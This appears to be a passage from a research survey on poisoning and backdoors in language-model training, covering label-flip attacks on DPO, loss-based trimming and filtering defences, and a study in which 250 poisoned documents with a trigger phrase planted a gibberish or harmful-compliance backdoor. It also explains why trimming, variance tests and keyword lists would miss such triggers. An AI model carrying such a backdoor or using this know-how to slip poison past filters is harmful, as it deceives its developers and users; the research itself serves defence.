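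Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested DR_DPO, an existing method that gives less weight to high-loss pairs, and designed a trimming method that does not use the loss. Their method relies on a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. In this model, flipping a pair changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, regardless of the model's current weights. The defender can calculate the size of this change before training, even if somebody has already flipped the pair, because a flip reverses only the direction of the change.

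The method ranks all N pairs by this potential impact and removes the top K, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. It does not identify which pairs the attacker flipped. If the largest impact among the remaining pairs is δ, any flips left among them can change the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Removing clean pairs also shifts the gradient, and the guarantee accounts for this shift separately.

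The main experiments used 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments, and the attacker flipped 30% of them. Yang and colleagues called this a severe stress test rather than a realistic rate. The attacker chose pairs at random, chose those with the greatest potential impact, or tried to produce a particular bad model. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data. This distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 possible responses per prompt, which is zero for identical models.

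| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Less weight on high-loss pairs | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming by impact | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming by impact, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Giving high-loss pairs less weight made every attack more effective. Yang and colleagues explain that as the model fits flipped labels, the clean pairs that contradict them become harder to fit. The method then gives less weight to those clean pairs, which increases the influence of the poisoned ones.

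When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming by impact removed all of them. The remaining distance of 0.018 came entirely from removing clean data, and removing 48,000 pairs from a data set with no poison produced the same distance.

Against targeted flips, plain trimming did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, which would lower their share from 30% to about 25%, but it also removed many influential clean pairs. A penalty for moving away from the reference model was far more effective, reducing the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming reduced it only to 0.118.

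At lower attack rates, the penalty could do more harm than the flips. In separate tests on three data sets with 5% targeted flips, every method with a penalty produced a model further from the clean one than ordinary DPO did. The models in the main experiments had only 384 adjustable weights, on top of a frozen text encoder, so the results may not carry over to training a full language model.

### Rare but valid examples

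Even without an attacker, an example can have a high loss because it is wrong or because it is rare and difficult. Language model developers face this ambiguity when they filter web text by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. *CCNet*, a 2020 collection of web text, sorts pages by perplexity under models trained on Wikipedia. According to *Surprise Masking* (2026), CCNet keeps even the pages with the highest perplexity because they can contain useful specialised text.

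Other developers have also benefited from removing the examples with the highest loss. *CCI4.0* (2025) compared models trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text with and without a loss filter. The filter made training more efficient and improved scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. It was meant to improve quality, and the comparison included no poisoned data.

The benefit of trimming depends on how bad the data were. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested two ways of finding wrong labels in Russian text. Confident Learning flags a label when a model trained on other examples predicts a different one. Dataset Cartography tracks how predictions on each example change during training, which is close to Shen and Sanghavi's idea. On a well-labelled set of 49,123 examples, the methods flagged 3.75% and 9.28% of the data, and removing those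 examples did not improve performance. On a set of 8,524 examples, removing the flagged ones was better than removing the same number at random, but no better than keeping everything.

One way to separate difficult text from bad text is to compare two models' losses. *Surprise Masking* describes Rho-1, a method that finds tokens whose loss is much higher under the model being trained than under a reference model trained on carefully chosen data. Rho-1 trains on these tokens instead of dropping them, since the reference model's lower loss shows that they can be learned. The method needs a trustworthy reference model, just as other defences need verified examples.

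Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculated how much error results from losing rare examples in a form of linear regression. Their learner caps each example's influence at τ instead of deleting the example. In the clean data, the probability that an example's influence exceeds u falls as u^(−q), so a smaller q means that rare examples carry more of the signal. The cap removes clean signal of order τ^(−(q−1)), while poison at a noise rate of η can add an error of order ητ. The best cap balances these two effects and is of order η^(−1/q), which gives an excess loss of order η^(2−2/q).

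For q = 2, the excess loss is proportional to η. Without rare, influential examples, it would normally be proportional to η². If the hidden constants were 1, 1% poison would give an excess loss of order 1% with such examples and 0.01% without them. These figures assume plentiful data. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the excess loss is of order η^(q/(q+2)), which is 10% for the same q, poison fraction and constants.

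### Backdoors from 250 documents

Halder and colleagues also trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage to the models' general quality grew roughly as a power of the share of corrupted text. By contrast, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly depends on the amount of clean training data.

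They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training data was proportional to model size, and the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was a passage of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

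The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

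In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

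When an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of safety. A noise rate of 0.00016% is far below what most of the theory allows, but the theory's guarantees cover average error, and a model can meet them while containing a working backdoor. A larger training set lowers the percentage without making the attack any harder.

Trimming becomes very imprecise at this scale. Shen and Sanghavi's defender dropped 2% of CIFAR-10, and dropping the same share of 260 billion tokens would remove 5.2 billion tokens to catch 420,000. If the defender dropped only as much as the attacker had added, the filter would work only if the poisoned documents had the highest loss in the data set, above every garbled or unusual web page. It might catch the gibberish attack, because no model can predict random tokens and their loss stays high throughout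 training. A document that switches to fluent German after the trigger would probably have a fairly ordinary average loss.

Tests based on variance have a similar difficulty. In Tran and colleagues' method, the separation between poisoned and clean examples needed to guarantee detection rises to about 1,900 standard deviations when poison makes up 0.00016% of a class. A content filter does not depend on the poisoned share, but its designers have to know what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of blocked terms to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a language model, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Such a list would not catch an unknown trigger in an otherwise harmless page.

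Partition voting's guarantee is a number of examples, so it does not weaken as the data set grows. But certifying against 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 models, even if they all vote the same way, and each could train on only about 1/500 of the data.
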